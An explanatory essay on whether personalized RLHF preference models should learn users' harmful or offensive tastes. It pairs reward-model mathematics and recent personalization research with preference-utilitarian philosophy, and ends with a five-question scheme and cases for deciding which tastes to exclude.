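# Should personalized preference models learn users' harmful or offensive tastes?

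## How a personalized preference model learns a taste, and where a taste can be kept out

A personalized preference model predicts which of several possible replies a particular person would rate highest. Companies that build AI chat assistants need such predictions because they cannot ask every user to judge every reply. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare replies. Developers train a preference model on these comparisons to score how much people would like any new reply, then train the language model that writes the replies to earn high scores. Researchers usually call the scoring model a reward model and the writing model the policy. In ordinary RLHF, all users share one preference model. A personalized model also takes account of who is asking, so it can score the same reply differently for a user who wants formal prose and a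 user who wants slang.

A user who enjoys jokes that humiliate people has an offensive taste, a liking for content that others find insulting, crude or shocking, whether or not it harms anyone. A user who wants an assistant to cheer him on as he stops taking his heart medication has a harmful preference, one that would damage the user or other people if satisfied. A designer can try to keep such preferences out of the preference model, or can let the model predict them accurately and have the deployed system refuse to act on them. How each option works depends on how the model turns a choice between two replies into a score.

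### From choices to scores

The raw material is a comparison. A person writes a prompt $x$, sees two candidate replies and picks one. Training turns many such picks into a function $r(x,y)$, which gives a single number to reply $y$ under prompt $x$. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. If $y^+$ is the reply the person chose and $y^-$ the one they passed over, then

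$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers $y^+$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any score difference into a number between 0 and 1. If one reply scores 3 and the other 1, the difference is 2 and the model predicts that the person will pick the first about 88% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual choice. In the example, this penalty is about 0.13 if the person picked the first reply and 2.13 if they picked the other.

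Only the difference between two replies' scores affects the model's prediction of which one a user will choose. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores of 100 and 50 explain a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0. Once each user has separate scores, each user also has a separate zero point, and often a separate scale. *PerSPL* (2026), a recent method for learning personal preferences from few labels, therefore requires scores to be comparable only within one user. So a raw score of 4 doesn't show that a reply is acceptable, and two users' raw scores don't show which of them is fonder of cruelty. Poddar and colleagues partly solve this by replacing the raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer this reply to others in the data, which always lies between 0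 and 1.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that when people compare the same two replies, a sufficiently flexible shared model ends up predicting the proportion who picked each. If one person in ten prefers a cruel joke to a kind one, the model predicts a 10% chance that each of the ten prefers the cruel joke, which corresponds to a score about 2.2 below the kind one. Ordinary RLHF therefore favors the majority's choice over a rare offensive taste, even if nobody decided to exclude that taste. It would adopt an offensive taste in the same way if most of the raters held it.

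### A score for each user

Personalization replaces $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ stands for the user. The Bradley–Terry formula stays as it was. Methods differ in how $u$ enters.

The simplest way to learn a user's taste is to train a separate model on that user's comparisons alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets and found this one a strong baseline, second best overall. However, most people rate only a handful of replies, and a model trained on so few ratings learns accidental patterns in them.

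A second approach gives each user an embedding, a short list of numbers that a common model reads along with the prompt. In one version by Li and colleagues, the embedding is the sum of a part that all users share and a personal offset; a newcomer gets the shared part only. A close relative builds the personal score as a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions,

$$r(x,y,u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

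so that the only thing peculiar to the user is the list of weights $w_{u,1},\dots,w_{u,K}$. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, report that ten responses from a user are enough to infer that user's score. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) keeps the weighted sum and tries to separate what users have in common from what divides them. This matters for the present question because, if one of the shared functions happened to track cruelty, a user's liking for it would sit in a single weight that a designer could read and set to zero. Nothing in the method guarantees that the functions will line up with such human categories.

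The approach of Poddar and colleagues doesn't need a stored user identity. An encoder network reads a few of the user's past choices and infers a latent variable, a hidden summary of how the user tends to choose, along with the uncertainty about it. The preference model then scores replies using that summary. In their tests with language models, the encoder worked from as few as two to eight answered comparisons. The method can also fail silently. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that with sparse data the model may ignore the latent variable and revert to scoring replies the same way for everyone.

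The last approach involves no training on the user's data. The system retrieves the user's earlier comparisons that most resemble the new prompt and gives them to a language model, which predicts the user's next choice. When Dong and colleagues retrieved three examples this way, accuracy was close to chance. They suspect this was because their model was small, with seven billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how a larger model would perform.

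Methods that use embeddings commonly train on a mixture of two losses. Li and colleagues devised the mixture for training a policy directly, and Dong and colleagues state it for a preference model:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x,u) + (1-\alpha)\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x,u_0)\Big]$$

The first term trains the model to predict a choice given the user's identity. The second trains it to predict the same choice with that identity replaced by a generic user $u_0$. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them; Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments. Both terms use the same comparisons, so a user's offensive choices also affect what strangers will get, unless the designer drops those choices from the second term. Suppose the model assigns 88% probability to a user's choice of a cruel joke when it has his identity and 10% when it does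 not. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the loss is about 1.2, nearly all of it from the generic term, and training moves the generic score a little toward the cruel joke.

In practice, these methods may capture an individual's taste less fully than the formulas suggest. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the mixed loss gave the best average accuracy, up to 6% better than one model per user. But for a simulated user who agreed with the majority only a third of the time, the separate model preserved the minority taste and the mixed one preserved only part of it. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged replies from language models, to test a method that learns a good starting point for each user's weights. The method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a single shared model. For the worst-predicted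 tenth of users, accuracy was about 38%, below chance. Some of that is luck, since the average person had only six conversations and half of each person's data went to testing, but people with unusual tastes are the most likely to be in that group.

A personalized policy can learn an unkind taste from a user's choices. Li and colleagues trained a policy on the choices of six simulated users, one of whom, played by the language model GPT-4, preferred unfriendly replies. The policy never saw a description of that preference. When GPT-4 then judged new replies on that user's behalf, the personalized policy won 100% of the time against a policy with ordinary training. Simulated users are far more consistent than human ones, so the experiment doesn't show how many comparisons a real person would have to supply.

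### One joke, from rating to reply

Suppose a user named Daniel asks an assistant for a joke to open his speech at his brother's wedding. The system offers two replies, a mild pun and a joke that mocks the bride's weight, and he picks the second. The system saves the prompt, the chosen reply, the rejected reply and Daniel's user ID. He makes a dozen similar choices over the following weeks.

In training, each of these records raises Daniel's score for replies like the one he chose and lowers it for replies like the one he passed over. Suppose he later asks for another joke and the policy drafts three. The preference model gives the cruel one 2.6 for Daniel, an absurd one 1.1 and a pun 0.6, so it predicts that he would choose the cruel joke over the absurd one about 82% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*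 (2026) lists the two usual ways to use such scores. In best-of-N sampling, the policy drafts several replies and the system sends the highest-scoring one, so Daniel gets the cruel joke. The other way is to train the policy on the scores, after which it drafts more cruel jokes for him.

A designer can stop the taste at four points along this route: collection, data filtering, training and serving.

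When collecting preferences, the system can avoid showing cruel candidates or asking anyone to rate them, so Daniel never has the chance to choose one. This protection is limited because models extrapolate. Li and colleagues simulated users who always chose the shorter of two summaries, and the trained policy gave those users empty replies, though the training data contained none. A model trained only on Daniel's choices of the slightly sharper of two mild jokes might similarly infer that he likes much sharper ones. But cruelty may not have a simple order as length does, so the parallel is only a reason for caution.

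At the filtering stage, before training starts, someone deletes the comparisons in which the chosen reply is abusive. This works only as well as the classifier or reviewer that identifies those replies. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which studies how to adapt a model to each person's toxicity sensitivity (how strongly they dislike toxic language), warns that classifier bias can pass into user profiles, and that an over-cautious system may suppress dialect, counter-speech and slurs that a group has reclaimed.

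A designer can also keep a taste out during training, by leaving the records in the data but limiting how far Daniel's scores may differ from everyone else's. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, writes each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation and includes a parameter that controls how much deviation the model allows. The paper uses this parameter to steady the estimates for people with few ratings, but it would also limit an offensive taste, along with every harmless quirk the user has. Cai and colleagues suggest a narrower approach, adding safety constraints to the training objective, though they note that their own method enforces none.

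The last point at which a taste can be kept out is serving. Here the preference model scores the cruel joke at 2.6, but a separate check removes it and Daniel gets the absurd one. This check is a serving limit, a rule or filter that stops the deployed system from producing certain replies, however high the preference model scores them. It needs its own standard, because Daniel's scores have no fixed zero and measure only what he likes. The other suggestion from Cai and colleagues is a shared safety model that filters outputs.

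### Exclusion and faithful representation

Exclusion keeps the preference out of the model at collection, filtering or training. Faithful representation lets the model predict the user's actual choices, including the objectionable ones, and relies on a limit at serving. Both may send Daniel the same absurd joke. Under exclusion, the model wrongly predicts that this is the joke he wants. Under faithful representation, the model correctly predicts that he would prefer an objectionable one, and the system overrides the prediction. The model therefore contains a usable record of his taste, which the system would act on if the serving limit failed. A designer can also combine the two approaches, for example by excluding harmful preferences and representing merely offensive ones.

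Published proposals for bounded personalization (adapting a system to each user only within limits that no user can change) mostly address the last of the four points. The idea dates back at least to *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a risk taxonomy and policy framework for training on personalized feedback. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) optimize personal preferences within a boundary set by universal values. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a system should not adapt to preferences for misinformation or harmful content, whatever the user wants. These proposals limit behavior, but they seldom specify whether the preference model may contain a taste that the system declines to serve. The training constraint that Cai and colleagues suggest is an exception.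 Gârbacea also asks that users be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, but this does not determine what the system may learn.

Few authors, if any, seem to argue outright for faithful representation, the view that a model should learn offensive tastes accurately so that a system can refuse them. The case for it has to be assembled largely from the practice of people who build preference datasets and publish each rater's own choices under an identifier instead of a majority verdict. That practice is weak support for the whole position, because researchers keep raw choices to study disagreement among volunteers, and their reasons do not automatically apply to a company that holds the same kind of record on its customers.

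## Does a harmful preference have any claim to be represented?

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over a question close to the designer's, whether preference utilitarianism should count harmful preferences. This is the theory that a society should choose whatever best satisfies its members' preferences, added together, so it counts a sadist's wish to see someone suffer along with everybody else's wishes. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that anyone who looks only at total satisfaction cannot distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. Most writers on the subject conclude that the sadist's wish should not count. That doesn't settle whether a preference model should learn it, because these writers were thinking about decisions, and a preference model also describes what people prefer.

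### Why some preferences should not count

The economist John Harsanyi, a preference utilitarian, argued that a society should filter people's preferences in two ways before weighing them. His chapter in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) starts from the principle of preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. But people often choose on the basis of false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Harsanyi's first filter therefore replaces their manifest preferences, which their behavior shows, with their true preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state to choose. The man who wants an assistant to encourage him as he stops his heart medication probably fails this test, since he would want something else if he understood what would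 happen to him.

Sadism can pass this filter, because a cruel person may be calm and well informed. Harsanyi's second filter removes sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that the obligation to satisfy anyone's preferences comes from general goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. The malicious person stays a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality "has no claim for a hearing". In a note, Harsanyi welcomes the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's general distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion for it, and leaves the problem for another occasion. His list therefore rules out plain malice but doesn't settle the case of Daniel, who likes a joke about the bride's weight and may bear her no ill will.

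John Rawls reached a similar conclusion from outside utilitarianism. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he objected that a utilitarian must weigh the pleasure people take in discriminating against one another by its intensity, like any other pleasure. In his own theory, the principles of justice come first and limit which satisfactions have value, so someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment. G. A. Cohen accepted the force of this objection in a 1989 article on what egalitarians should equalize, but thought a defender of equal welfare could meet it by counting only inoffensive welfare. If that is right, people are owed no compensation for being refused a cruel pleasure, so a system that withholds Daniel's favorite joke need not give him another reply he would enjoy as much.

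The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what I do or get, from external preferences, which concern what other people do or get. He drew this distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), according to BLTC Research's short dictionary entry *Preference*. My wish to be rich and yours both go into the calculation, but my wish that you be poor stays out, because including it would count some people's interests twice.

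Dworkin later rested the case on consistency. Suppose a Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their wishes satisfied because they are Jews. Dworkin argued that utilitarianism is appealing because it weighs everyone's wishes on one scale, so a utilitarian cannot consistently count a wish to abandon that scale. He rejected the reply that counting the wish only acknowledges the Nazi's disappointment without endorsing his theory. He made the same argument about a harmless-looking case, a town whose people adore a woman named Sarah and want her wishes to count double.

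Dworkin used the argument to protect people whose tastes others despise. He held that nobody should suffer a disadvantage merely because officials or fellow citizens think his way of living ignoble, and he applied this to people who read pornography in private. The majority's disgust at their reading is an external preference. So a designer who excludes a crude taste because most people find it contemptible is acting on the kind of preference Dworkin wanted to keep out. But he allowed that government could restrict pornography if there were evidence that reading it in private increased violent crime.

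Daniel's preference is hard to classify as personal or external. It is personal in form, since it concerns a joke that he will receive, but the joke's appeal depends on someone else's humiliation. BLTC Research notes that critics doubt whether anyone can draw a clear line between the two kinds, and Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, has a separate heading for personal preferences based on external ones.

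Amartya Sen's "Paretian liberal" example, from a 1970 paper, shows that preferences about other people's lives can cause trouble even without malice. There is one copy of a racy novel, and either the prudish Mr A reads it, the less prudish Ms B reads it, or nobody does. Mr A would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Ms B to it. Ms B would most like Mr A to read it, because she thinks it would do him good, but she would rather read it herself than see it wasted.

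Suppose each of them decides only about their own reading. Mr A chooses not to read the book if the alternative is that nobody reads it, while Ms B chooses to read it. So she should end up with the book, even though both of them prefer that he read it instead. Letting people run their own lives therefore conflicts with the mildest rule for respecting preferences, which is to avoid an outcome when everyone prefers another. Sen and Williams conclude that the strength of a desire does not measure its moral importance. Mr A may care more about whether Ms B reads the book than about whether he does, but he is entitled to decide only about his own reading.

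In all these cases the sum also counts the victim. A personalized preference model has no such sum, because its score depends on one user. In a utilitarian total the bride's humiliation would at least offset Daniel's amusement, but his model offsets it only to the extent that the part shared with other users reflects their distaste for such jokes. Another part of the system therefore has to protect people who are absent from the conversation.

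### Filtering preferences and limiting outcomes

Goodin asks where in a decision process that protection should apply. An output filter rules out certain options, however much satisfaction they would produce. An input filter leaves out certain kinds of desire when preferences are added up. Most constitutional rights work as output filters. If a majority passes a law to silence a minority, for example, a court can strike it down. Input filters are rare in public life, though the idea is old. Rousseau wanted people's "particular wills" left out when a community works out its general will.

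A serving limit is an output filter, and exclusion resembles an input filter. The two can lead to different replies even when both stop the worst one because, as Goodin explains in a note, people's perverse preferences still shape how they rank the options left after the worst are removed. Removing every option that might evoke a perverse preference doesn't solve this, since it also discards people's decent preferences about those options.

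To illustrate the effect with numbers, suppose Daniel's score for a joke is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on wit and 0.8 on cruelty, and the policy drafts one more joke, a sly dig at the groom's stammer.

| Joke | Wit | Cruelty | Daniel's score | Score with cruelty left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bride's weight | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| The groom's stammer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Absurd joke | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
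| Pun | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A serving limit might block the first joke but pass the second, about the stammer, as too mild to block. Daniel would then hear the second joke, which wins only because it is cruel. If the model gives no credit for cruelty, he gets the absurd joke instead. But the absurd joke only narrowly beats the one about the bride, which would have won on merit if it were slightly wittier. An input filter stops a taste from counting as a reason, but it doesn't rule out any particular result. Goodin therefore keeps output filters as a second line of defense, for whatever gets past the input filters.

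Goodin wants the input filter mainly to protect people's dignity. He argues that people show respect or disrespect through their attitudes and motives, even when no action follows. On his view, a state that weighs racists' wishes and then blocks the outcome on constitutional grounds has already insulted its citizens by treating those wishes as worth weighing. This argument may apply only weakly to an assistant, because Goodin also holds that indignities work mostly through symbols and gestures, and the bride will never see the weights in Daniel's profile. It is stronger where the weighing is visible, for instance if a company listed contempt for some group among the styles a user could select.

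To explain how someone who respects preferences can refuse to count some of them, Goodin looks for reasons within people's own preferences rather than appealing to an outside ideal. Where other people are at risk, he relies partly on Harsanyi's point about sympathy and partly on a bargain in which each person gives up his meddlesome wishes on condition that everyone else does the same. The bargain is weakest for the people who most need protection. Goodin admits that the majority will never need the forbearance of some persistent minorities, and that tolerance of them has to rest on moral principle. Among an assistant's users, large groups could likewise plausibly agree not to have it demean one another, but a small group would have little to offer in return.

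Goodin borrows a more ingenious argument, about sadists, from Hegel's discussion of master and slave, as the political theorist Jon Elster retells it. Kicking a man satisfies a sadist more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the man's greater dignity, so the sadist's own taste implies a preference that public policy uphold human dignity. This doesn't seem to work, because a person can depend on something without wanting it protected. A burglar, for example, depends on other people owning things worth stealing, but that doesn't make him want them to have locks.

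### Recording a preference without counting it

The arguments so far concern which wishes may serve as reasons for a law, a distribution of goods or an act. None of them requires the decision-maker to be ignorant of those wishes, and some require knowing about them. Nobody can apply Harsanyi's second filter, for example, without first recognizing malice. Goodin goes further and criticizes economists for reducing a preference to a bare ranking. He thinks they should ask why people want what they want, what else they want and how their desires fit together, and that only this richer information justifies leaving a preference out. A record that Daniel chose one reply over another is the kind of ranking Goodin finds inadequate. A designer who deletes such a record based only on the chosen text doesn't know whether Daniel liked the reply's cruelty or its timing.

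His practical proposal also leaves the preference visible. He suggests extending the rules of parliamentary debate, which already bar personal abuse of members, to stop legislators from voicing racist justifications in the chamber. Voters would keep their opinions, politicians could boast of their motives outside, and their votes could still reflect what constituents wanted. He writes that the crucial thing is to stop the decision-making apparatus "from taking official cognizance of" such preferences, not to stop people from having or voicing them.

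Whether a preference model takes official cognizance of a taste depends on what the system does with the score. Taken as a prediction, Daniel's 2.6 means that he would probably pick the joke about the bride over the others. The prediction is true or false, and his next choice can test it. A developer might use it to estimate how often a serving limit will frustrate users, and then it counts in nobody's favor. The score takes on a second function in best-of-N sampling, where the system sends the reply $y^*$ that maximizes it:

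$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\; r(x,y,u)$$

Each bit of predicted liking for cruelty has become a reason to send something cruel, weighted by its intensity, which is the calculation that Rawls objected to. Training a policy on the scores takes this further. A common objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y,u)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before this training, KL measures how far the first has moved from the second, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take the joke about the bride at 2.6 and the absurd joke at 1.1. If the starting policy wrote them equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy writes the cruel one about 4.5 times as often. It now does so without consulting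 the score at all, and no later step can find the taste among the policy's reasons and set it aside.

So the same model, with the same numbers in it, can be a description in one use and an objective in another. If developers build a preference model only in order to maximize it, recording a taste and counting it are one act, and "may not count" does imply "may not be recorded". The implication fails once the designer puts a step between the record and the objective. In models that write the score as a weighted sum of shared functions $\phi_k$, the step is easy to state:

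$$r_{\text{count}}(x,y,u) = \sum_{k\in A} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

$A$ is the set of functions the designer allows to count. The model still holds all of Daniel's weights $w_{u,k}$, but the system maximizes $r_{\text{count}}$, which gives his liking for cruelty no credit. The last column of the table shows this calculation. This approach is closer than deletion to what Goodin defended, because the preference stays in the model but isn't treated as a reason.

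The arrangement works only if some learned function happens to track cruelty. It also leaves Daniel's weight in storage, where a later engineer could put it back into the sum with a one-line change. A designer who doubts that the separation will last has a good practical reason to delete the taste, and users' privacy may be another. Accepting everything in Harsanyi and Rawls doesn't commit a designer to either reason, because both depend on how far the designer can trust an organization.

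### Tastes that users disown

Sometimes the best reason not to count a preference is that the person who has it would rather not have it. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't. Goodin argues that when someone gives way to a desire he would rather be without, setting the desire aside respects his preferences taken as a whole. Elsewhere in the same book, he uses tobacco to show how badly choices can mislead. He notes that the World Health Organization defines addiction by the attempt to stop and the failure to do so, and the failed attempts are better evidence of what the smoker wants than the cigarettes he goes on smoking. Harsanyi's later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, also discusses drug addiction when distinguishing actual preferences from informed ones.

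Suppose a woman recovering from an eating disorder uses an assistant late at night and consistently picks replies that praise her for skipping meals. In the morning she tells it that she doesn't want such replies. A model trained on her choices will correctly predict what she picks the next night, but a system that chooses replies to match that prediction will give her the ones she asked not to get.

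Deleting the midnight choices would throw away evidence of when her instruction matters most. A system that kept both could treat the prediction from her choices as a warning and the instruction as the goal. Someone has to ask her for the instruction, because comparisons between replies don't reveal it. The case for following it can't rest on its strength. Goodin points out in a note that if preferences differed only in strength, nobody would have grounds for systematically favoring a weak second-order wish over a strong first-order desire. Favoring the wish requires appealing to something like the person's self-image or self-respect, which is a moral premise that no amount of choice data can supply.

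Goodin extends the argument to wishes that people have never expressed. His example, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who understands the risks and refuses to wear a seat belt. Given the driver's plans and commitments, the refusal is probably inconsistent with other things he wants, and a policy-maker may act on those deeper preferences. This is much riskier, because anybody can claim to know what another person deep down prefers. Goodin trusts public officials to make this judgment because he thinks they have no personal stake in the choice and voters can remove them.

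An AI company meets neither condition. It profits when users stay and is harmed when a conversation makes the news, and dissatisfied users can leave but can't vote its managers out. It can therefore justify discounting a taste that a user has explicitly disowned, but it has little basis for declaring what he really wants. The man with the heart condition has disowned nothing. If the assistant refuses to cheer him on, the justification is that he may die, and its designer should say so instead of attributing the refusal to his own wishes.

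### Respect for unpopular tastes

A person who enjoys gallows humor or obscenity might object on his own behalf to having those tastes excluded. The company removes the tastes it dislikes from its model of him, then serves him according to the edited version. Preference autonomy and Dworkin's rule against penalizing people for tastes that others think low both seem to forbid this. The objection is stronger for minorities, because a filter aimed at abuse may also catch their ordinary way of talking.

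This objection largely succeeds against excluding tastes that are merely offensive, because disgust is a poor reason for treating one person's amusement as worth less than another's. It doesn't show that harmful preferences should be represented. Respecting Daniel as someone with projects of his own means leaving him free to pursue them, but it doesn't require helping him humiliate his sister-in-law in front of her family. Nor does it give him a right to have a company keep a complete profile of him, which many people would not want. Respect does rule out telling him that the laundered score is what he likes.

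Designers' motives will often mix concern about harm with distaste. Dworkin found the same mixture in objections to the public display of pornography, and would permit restrictions only if they did no serious damage to the people restricted. Zoning could put the shops in one district, provided that customers had to travel no farther than they would for stereo equipment or second-hand books. The law could not forbid plain wrapping for mail orders, because the only purpose of such a ban would be to embarrass customers. By analogy, an assistant that tells crude jokes only on request makes the people who like them type one extra sentence. An assistant that never learns that anybody likes them places a greater burden on those people, and its designer would need to show harm to justify it.

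### Judgements hidden in the data

Another objection to exclusion is that it can mislead other people who use the model. If someone removes the cruel choices before training, the result is still called a preference model, and researchers who use it may conclude that the population contains hardly any cruel people. People can read, dispute and amend a serving limit, but they may never learn that comparisons were deleted. This also undermines Goodin's own defense of laundering, which relies on the people overruled being able to judge the results afterward, when many of them will come to approve. They can't do that if they don't know about the deletion.

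A defender of exclusion can answer that no dataset is free of such judgements. Sen and Williams observe that any moral principle requires leaving out certain kinds of information. A model that counts every choice by its strength leaves out who gets hurt and why the user chose as he did. The defender is right, so the designer can't avoid the judgement by collecting everything, and has a reason to write it down. Publishing the exclusion rule, with the number of comparisons it removed, would answer most of the objection. Keeping the full record and restricting what counts would answer more of it, because a critic with access could change the set $A$ and see which replies changed. A model with deliberate gaps would still be unsuitable for studying what people actually prefer.

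### Norms that fit a role

The arguments above start from preferences and concern which ones to exclude. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think this is the wrong place to start. They criticize what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and tries to align AI systems with them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable to hold. Neither does the Bradley–Terry formula, which fits a taste for cruelty as readily as a taste for brevity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with the normative standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate those standards.

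On this view, a user's preference has no standing claim to be satisfied or recorded. Whether it matters depends on the role of the person or system serving the user. A doctor whose patient wants to stop his heart medication writes this in his chart because her profession expects an accurate record, but the same profession forbids her to applaud the decision. A bookseller who kept notes on which customers laughed at cruel jokes would be overstepping, even if he never acted on them. Since recording a preference without giving it weight is normal in some roles and inappropriate in others, one answer probably won't suit all personalized systems. A tool for comedy writers may need to learn tastes that a school's homework helper should not learn.

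The proposal leaves much of the difficulty to the negotiation. Norms that stakeholders agree on can reflect a majority's prejudices as easily as a utilitarian sum can, and the people a reply would hurt are often missing from both the negotiation and the conversation. Roles also leave many cases undecided. General-purpose assistants are so new that nobody has settled how they should behave, and even human speechwriters, whose trade is much older, would not all give Daniel the same advice about the joke.

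## Drawing the line: which tastes are excluded, and who decides

Even if designers agree that a preference model should ignore some tastes, they still have to decide which ones. Words such as "toxic" and "inappropriate" don't help much, because they cover swearing, sex scenes and encouragement to starve, and the reasons for refusing these have almost nothing in common. Designers do better to consider each reason separately and to judge each kind of reply in a specific kind of situation, since the same words can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

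### Five questions in order

1. Is the content illegal to make or to hold? If so, the system should never write it, show it as a candidate reply or keep it in a dataset.
2. Would the reply harm someone other than the user? If so, the system should refuse it whatever the user prefers, and should give the preference no weight when it ranks other replies.
3. Would the reply harm the user? If the harm is serious, the system should refuse. If it is minor, or an adult understands the risk and accepts it, a warning is usually enough.
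4. Does the reply only offend? Then the system may learn the taste and satisfy it for people who have it, while leaving it off for everybody else.
5. Does a context such as fiction, satire or research change any of these answers? If so, the designer goes back and revises the answer.

Legality comes first because the law can determine what a company may record as well as what its system may send. A company that kept a preference comparison containing child sexual abuse material would possess that material, so it cannot represent that taste faithfully. Much other law concerns sending or publishing, so a company may be able to keep a threatening message for study even though it must not help anyone deliver it.

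Harm to others comes before harm to the user because people can accept a risk for themselves but not on a stranger's behalf. Offense comes late because disgust is quick, and a reviewer who starts with it will reject a reply for swearing but pass a kindly worded one that praises a starving woman for her discipline. A classifier trained to detect insults will also pass that reply, because it contains none.

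Context comes last because the designer has to know which harm is at stake before judging whether the context removes it. A villain's threats in a novel don't make anyone fear for their safety, so fiction removes that harm. But a working poison recipe is still harmful when a character recites it. Fiction also doesn't always make content legal. English law, for example, bans possessing pornographic drawings of children.

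### Five cases

A user who likes replies full of profanity breaks no law and hurts nobody. The taste is only offensive, and the people it would offend aren't in the conversation, so the system can learn it and swear in its replies. An email he asks it to write to a junior colleague is different, because swearing at her could harm her. The learned taste should therefore affect replies to the user but not text he intends to send to others.

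Dark humor about death, illness or disaster usually has no particular victim. A cancer patient may want an assistant that can joke about her funeral, and solemn sympathy would serve her badly. Possible harm to the user needs more care, because a man who jokes about suicide may be coping or may be planning it, and the joke can be word for word the same. The preference model can retain his taste for such jokes, but the system should suspend it when he shows signs of distress in the current conversation, because his past choices are poor evidence of his current state.

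Adults in many countries can legally read explicit fiction about other adults, and invented characters can't be hurt. Offense alone isn't a reason to refuse, so the system can write such fiction for an adult who requests it. It should not do so if a character is a recognizable real person, because the story can harm that person, or if the reader is under 18, because the company has a duty of care that it doesn't have toward adults. A preference model trained on a teenager's choices might correctly learn that he likes such stories, but the system should still refuse to write them.

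Racist jokes are the hardest of the five. A joke the user sends to a colleague can plainly harm her, but one he reads alone harms nobody directly, and he could say that it belongs with gallows humor. One reason to exclude the taste anyway is that people tell jokes in order to pass them on, and an assistant can supply them without limit. Another is that repeated exposure may deepen contempt. *Personalisation within bounds*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and three colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, cites research on "incel" forums and white power communities, where contact with like-minded people hardens members' beliefs. Applying that finding to one man and his assistant is partly a guess. The first reason is enough to treat the taste as harmful to others and exclude it by default. Satire that makes the racist the butt of the joke is different and should be allowed.

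At every setting, the system should refuse to praise self-harm because of the harm to the user, which can be severe and permanent. People who seek out such praise sometimes disown the wish themselves. The system may still help a novelist write a character who admires her own scars, as long as the story isn't a way for the user to hear the praise addressed to herself.

The exclusion also has to be narrow. Someone who has injured herself may prefer frank, calm replies without a lecture, and this preference harms nobody. A filter that deleted every comparison mentioning self-harm would also remove the evidence of this preference, and the system could then offer her only boilerplate.

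### Where the published frameworks stop

Kirk and colleagues list the possible benefits and risks of personalization for individuals and for society. For individuals, the benefits are efficiency, usefulness, autonomy and companionship. The risks are the effort of giving feedback, addiction, reinforced bias, profiling, a tendency to treat software as a person, and loss of privacy. For society, the benefits are inclusion, representation of diverse views, participation and productivity. The risks are unequal access, polarization, malicious use, lost jobs and environmental damage. Kirk and colleagues drew the list from earlier taxonomies of AI harms and from research on recommender systems and social media, and they describe it as a first version.

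Many of the benefits and risks on the list are two sides of the same feature. A more useful assistant is also more addictive, and a more sympathetic one invites unhealthy attachment. Learning users' offensive tastes likewise gives them more autonomy and represents people whose manners the company doesn't share, but it can also feed them more of what they already like. Because users rate only what they have seen, their next ratings confirm the pattern. The malicious uses on the list include adapting a model to write misogynistic comments in bulk. The list doesn't weigh these benefits and risks against each other, which is left to a policy framework.

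The framework divides decisions among three tiers. Tier One contains fixed restrictions on replies that are very likely illegal under national or supranational law, such as terrorist content, written child sexual abuse material and threats of violence. The model provider must enforce these restrictions. In Tier Two, a model provider or an application developer sets restrictions and requirements according to its own values, such as requiring several viewpoints on a contentious topic. In Tier Three, users state what kinds of replies they want. No tier may override the one above it. Kirk and colleagues would mostly block requests that violate Tier One, but suggest that requests that break a Tier Two restriction could trigger a warning, educational material or an offer of support.

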